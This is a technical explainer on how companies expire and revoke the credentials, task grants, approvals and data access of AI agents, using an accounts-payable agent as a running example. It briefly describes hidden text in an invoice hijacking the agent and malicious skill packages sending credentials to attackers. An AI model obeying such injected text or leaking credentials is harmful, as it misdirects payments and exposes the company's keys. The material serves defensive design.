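Suppose the treasurer's sample shows at 10:40 that the accounts-payable agent has drafted several payments to the wrong accounts. Its task ends at 11:00, but the company wants to stop it now. Expiry ends authority at a time fixed in advance, while revocation ends it sooner. The company must first decide what to revoke, because a working agent relies on four things that can end at different times.

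Four things an agent holds can expire or be revoked: the credential that proves its identity, the task grant, the approval of a specific payment, and the right to use data it has already read, including copies in its notes.

| What ends | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credential | requests that rely on it | the grant, so the agent can resume with a new credential |
| The task grant | new reads and drafts | the agent's identity, its finished drafts and its copies of data |
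| The approval of one payment | that payment | the draft, which the treasurer can approve again |
| The right to use an invoice's data | further use and disclosure, if something enforces the rule | copies that other people already have |

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state between tasks, warns of tokens that last longer than the consent behind them. It found almost no research on retiring a token when the authority behind it lapses.

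### Keys without an end date

Many agent tools still depend on keys that stay valid until someone replaces them. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, used a language model to read the introductory documentation of 5,205 open-source MCP server projects. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. The model couldn't classify the credentials in another 26.4%, so the true share of static keys may be higher. The documentation describes how developers expect people to set up a server, which may differ from how companies run it. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells tools for managing such credentials.

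Measurements of running servers give different proportions. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found static tokens or keys on 29.00% of 7,973 live servers and OAuth on 30.45%, so almost half of the servers that required a credential used static ones. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers and found that 380 lacked OAuth. The static tokens in its reports to developers were often predictable or empty. The three samples are too different to show a trend.

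A key with no expiry date is especially dangerous if it leaks, because leaks often go unnoticed. According to *Keys on Doormats* (2026), API credentials exposed on websites stayed public for 12 months on average, and only about 10% disappeared in the first month. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

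Some skill packages are built to steal credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) identified 520 skills that exposed credentials, 68 of which sent them to attacker-controlled servers. After hardcoded credentials were removed from 107 repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies, so the exposure ends only when the credentials expire or are revoked.

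### How an agent gets short-lived credentials

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely used standard for giving running programs identities and short-lived credentials. The accounts-payable agent's identifier could be `spiffe://company.example/accounts-payable`. When the agent starts, a provisioning service checks information about the program and the machine it runs on against the company's policy. If they match, the service issues a certificate that ties the identifier to a new cryptographic key and expires after, for example, five minutes. The agent's software automatically replaces the certificate before it expires.

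The certificate only identifies the agent making the call. To work on the invoices, the agent's software presents the certificate to the authorization server, which issues an access token for the task. The certificate and the token can have different lifetimes. Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it, but a thief who copies the certificate also needs its private key.

Kasselman and colleagues base their IETF draft on SPIFFE and OAuth. The draft requires every agent credential to have an explicit expiry time and says credentials should be short-lived, but it sets no maximum lifetime. It calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" because they don't identify the agent, usually last a long time and are difficult to replace. The language model must never have access to credentials. Instead, the surrounding software attaches them to requests. Hidden text therefore can't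 trick the model into revealing a key, but it can still lead the model to request actions for which the software will use the key.

These rules come from the July 2026 version by Kasselman and colleagues. `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, from the IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE), replaces it. Adoption by the group doesn't make the draft a standard.

### What a shorter lifetime achieves

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Whether they are a good one depends on how much an agent or a thief can do before the credential expires. If a thief is equally likely to copy a token at any point in its life, the average time left is half its lifetime:

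*average time left = L / 2*

The table assumes that a thief makes ten calls a second and that each of the company's 1,000 agents renews its token once per lifetime.

| Lifetime | Average time left | Calls possible in the average time left | Calls possible in a full lifetime | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 18,000 | 36,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 4,500 | 9,000 | 4,000 |
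| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1,500 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 300 | 600 | 60,000 |

Shortening the lifetime from 60 minutes to five cuts the exposure by a factor of 12 but requires 12 times as many renewals. It also makes the agents more dependent on the service that issues the tokens. If agents renew only at expiry and their renewals are spread evenly, a ten-minute outage interrupts about 167 of the 1,000 agents when tokens last 60 minutes, and all of them when tokens last five.

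A short lifetime protects very well against misuse of a token found in an old log or a copied repository, because the token will have expired. It protects much less against a thief who uses the token immediately. At ten calls a second, reading all 40 invoices takes four seconds, and no practical lifetime is that short. The €20,000 total and the ban on releasing payments limit the damage in those first seconds.

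### An agent that can still renew

Expiry stops a thief who has only a copied token, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the agent itself. Suppose hidden text in an invoice hijacks the agent at 10:07. Its credential expires at 10:10, and the agent's software obtains a new one, as it does every five minutes. The renewal checks pass because the program and the machine haven't changed.

The draft uses each renewal to check the agent again. Kasselman and colleagues list possible evidence, including measurements of the software, the configuration, hardware-backed proof and statements from the operator. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which attributes the credential contains and how long it lasts. The company could also require that the grant is still in force, that the clerk still has access to invoices and that nobody has raised an alarm about the agent's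 drafts. These extra conditions are more useful against hidden text, which changes what the agent does but not the program that runs it.

Refusing to renew a credential is a slow form of revocation, taking effect within the credential's lifetime. It works only if the other credentials are short-lived too. If the authorization server has already issued a 60-minute access token, withholding the next five-minute certificate may leave that token usable for most of the hour.

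### Tasks that outlast their grant

Suppose the agent still has nine invoices to process at 10:55. If it can extend its own grant, the 11:00 limit does little to restrict it, so the clerk or someone else with the necessary authority has to approve the extension. The new grant must also carry over the running total. If the agent has already drafted €18,500, it should have €1,500 left. A fresh allowance of €20,000 would let it draft €38,500 in total.

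If nobody will be available at 10:55, the clerk could authorize one 30-minute extension in advance, limited to invoices from the original batch. Without an extension, the agent should stop at 11:00 and leave a list of unfinished invoices. The finance system should check that the grant has not expired when it creates a draft, because a request sent at 10:59 may wait in a queue until after 11:00.

The same end time limits sub-agents. Suppose the orchestrator creates one at 10:20 and the sub-agent asks for 60 minutes. It gets 40, because a child token can't outlive its parent:

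*end = min(10:20 + 60 minutes, 11:00) = 11:00*

The sub-agent can use eight five-minute credentials in turn instead of one 40-minute credential, which gives the company seven chances to refuse a renewal. If the clerk extends the orchestrator's grant to 11:30, the sub-agent's token still expires at 11:00 unless the orchestrator issues another. If the clerk revokes the orchestrator's grant at 10:30, the sub-agent's token still shows an 11:00 expiry, so the finance system needs another way to detect the revocation.

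### How long an approval should last

An approval can legitimately remain valid after the agent's grant to prepare the action expires. Suppose the treasurer approves a payment at 10:58 and the payment service is ready to send it at 11:03, when the agent's grant has expired. The payment can go ahead if the approval is still valid, because the agent finished the draft before its grant expired and the payment service has its own authority to send money.

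If the clerk instead revoked the grant at 10:59 because the agent had been drafting payments to the wrong accounts, the payment service should hold all of the agent's unsent payments, including approved ones, until someone has checked them. The system therefore needs to record why a grant ended as well as when.

An approval's lifetime should depend on how quickly the facts behind it can change. A few hours may be reasonable for an invoice from a regular supplier, but a purchase at a fluctuating market price may need an approval that lasts only minutes. An approval for one payment is also limited by expiring once it is used. An end date is even more important for a standing approval, such as permission to pay one supplier up to €500 at a time, because it stays valid after each payment.

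### How services learn about a revocation

The simplest way to detect a revoked token is to check it with the authorization server at every call, which is known in OAuth as token introspection. The server returns whether the token is active and what it permits, so a revocation takes effect at the next call. But 1,000 agents each making ten calls a second would generate 36 million checks an hour, compared with 12,000 renewals an hour for five-minute tokens. The finance system could cache each result for 30 seconds to reduce the load, but a revoked agent could then make up to 300 more calls.

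Services can instead subscribe to security notifications. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a standard for notifying services of events such as a disabled account or the suspected reuse of a stolen token. A service that receives such a notice should end the session, discard stored tokens, reduce the agent's privileges or check the policy again. The draft requires the service to enforce the change "without undue delay" but sets no time limit.

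The company can combine the methods, since each fails differently.

| Method | When the revocation takes effect | If the connection to the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to renew a five-minute token | within five minutes | agents stop as their tokens expire |
| Check the token at every call | at the next call | the service must refuse every call or accept calls unchecked |
| Send a security notification | when the notification arrives | the old token works until it expires |

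A five-minute token with notifications is probably enough for routine reads of invoices, but when an agent releases a payment, the extra check at the time of the call is worth the small delay.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest estimating how much an agent can do with outdated authority:

*calls at risk = v × (L + d)*

Here *v* is the number of calls per second, *L* is the token's lifetime and *d* is the time a revocation notice takes to reach the issuer. If the notice takes 20 seconds, an agent could obtain a five-minute token just before it arrives and, at ten calls per second, make 3,200 calls after the revocation.

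### Revoking one link in a delegation graph

When a company revokes one delegation, it has to decide which other agents should lose authority. Suppose the payments orchestrator and another orchestrator, which answers suppliers' questions, both let a shared assistant read purchase orders. The assistant lets a translation agent read them too. The company then withdraws the payments orchestrator's delegation to the assistant.

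A system that revokes everything below the withdrawn link would cut off both the assistant and the translation agent, even though the second orchestrator still authorizes them. The opposite mistake can occur when a chain crosses company boundaries. If another company runs the translation agent, and the agent's only authority came through the withdrawn link, the first company's system may revoke the assistant but leave the translation agent authorized.

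VERA, the system that Liu and colleagues built, revokes exactly the agents that have no remaining chain of authority:

*revoked(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)*

*G* is the graph of delegations for one permission, *e* is the withdrawn link, and *reach* is the set of agents connected to an original source of authority by an unbroken chain. The backslash means "except those in". In the purchase-order example, the set of revoked agents is empty because both agents still have a chain through the second orchestrator.

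When several links are withdrawn at once, the program has to remove all of them before it works out who is still connected. If the company withdraws both orchestrators' delegations, the assistant and the translation agent should lose access. But a program that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph finds that neither one affects anybody, so it revokes nobody's access. In random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the cases they sampled.

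VERA uses signed records so that a service can check the result without contacting a central authority. The delegating organisation signs each link, and the organisation running the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted. Signing the list prevents someone from hiding a surviving link to make an authorized agent appear cut off.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 recorded runs of agents built with LangGraph, a common agent framework. The runs covered 25 combinations of workflow and input, and in 13 of these at least one agent received authority from several parents. The table compares the methods on 1,960 withdrawals.

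| Method | Exactly the right agents revoked | Shared agents with another valid parent that kept access |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | 320 of 320 |
| Revoke everything below the link | 35.7% | 0 of 320 |

A third method, which revoked only agents within one organisation, was right in 49.0% of cases. It missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed an organisational boundary. The tests used controlled workloads, so the percentages don't show how often companies would have this problem. Checking the signatures for 2,000 agents took almost half a second, but a service does this when it receives a revocation, not at every call.

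VERA works out who should lose authority but doesn't send out the revocations, so a service that hasn't received one will continue to accept the agent. The rule also assumes that one valid chain is enough to keep authority. If a payment requires authority from both a drafter and an approver, withdrawing either should stop it, so this case needs a different rule. If an attacker has stolen the assistant's key, the company should revoke the assistant completely, however many valid parents it has.

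### Authority that depends on current evidence

An agent's authority may need to change even when nobody has revoked anything. Suppose the company let the accounts-payable agent draft payments of up to €5,000 because it performed well in tests on euro invoices from regular suppliers. If the company then switches to a new model, the test results are still accurate for the old model but don't show how well the agent performs now.

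Shajari proposes tying authority to such evidence, which must be both valid and applicable to the current situation. When something changes, the system identifies the evidence that depended on it, determines what the remaining evidence supports and applies the company's policy. In this case, the policy might reduce the limit to €1,000 until the new model has passed the tests. The agent's credential, the grant and the written policy stay the same.

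The system also has to stop actions that it authorized before the change. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch, and attaches it to every authorized action. For example, the system may approve a trading order under epoch 41 and place it in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, and the epoch becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the enforcement point rejects it because it still carries epoch 41. The agent can request authorization again under the new limit.

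The epoch advances whenever the agent's authority changes, including when it grows. Even an order within both the old and new limits therefore has to go through authorization again. This takes some time but avoids having to work out which queued actions a change affects.

Shajari tested the design only with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The scenarios included reducing and restoring the agent's authority and refusing outdated orders. They show that the mechanism can work, but not that a company can reliably identify everything its evidence depends on. In the invoice task, the system would have to detect the new model and determine that the old tests didn't cover it. If it failed to do either, the €5,000 limit would stay in place.

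### A request that times out before its grant is revoked

Suppose the agent asks the finance system at 10:39 to create a €4,000 draft for invoice A-117 and receives no reply within 30 seconds. At 10:40, the clerk revokes the grant because of the payments to the wrong accounts. The agent is no longer allowed to retry, but the original request could be in any of three states.

| What happened to the request | Effect of the revocation | What the company still has to do |
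|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | prevents another attempt | confirm that it won't arrive late |
| It is waiting in a queue | stops it only if the finance system checks the grant again or cancels the request | ask for cancellation |
| The finance system created the draft, but the reply got lost | none | find the draft and decide whether to delete it |

The agent is barred from retrying and may also have lost permission to ask about the first attempt. A party with separate authority, such as the clerk or a recovery service, has to ask instead.

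Zhou and Zhang distinguish three abilities that help with recovery: cancelling a submitted request, recognizing a duplicate and reporting whether a request succeeded. A service may offer only some of them. Recognizing duplicates helps little here because no retry is allowed. The company needs the finance system to report the outcome, and preferably to cancel the request if it hasn't finished. A company choosing a payments system for agents should check that the system can do both before relying on revocation in an emergency.

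Until the outcome is known, Zhou and Zhang would keep a record of the request, its uncertain status and the version of the grant that authorized it. If the clerk gives another agent a new grant at 10:50 to finish the batch, that grant should exclude invoice A-117 and the €4,000 reserved for it.

### Data that the agent already has

Revoking the grant prevents the agent from reading more invoices, but the agent may already have copied account numbers into its notes or a summary. A company can limit further use by keeping those notes in storage it controls and removing the agent's access to them when it revokes the grant. If the company needs to keep the records for an audit, the accountant can retain access. Checks on outgoing messages must still cover anything the agent derived from the invoices.

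Backups can undo part of this work. If someone restores the agent's saved state the next morning, the account numbers and unfinished requests may return. *Always-On Agents* warns that a restored agent may also repeat finished actions through slightly different requests. The company should check every restored grant, approval and request against current records before the agent resumes work.
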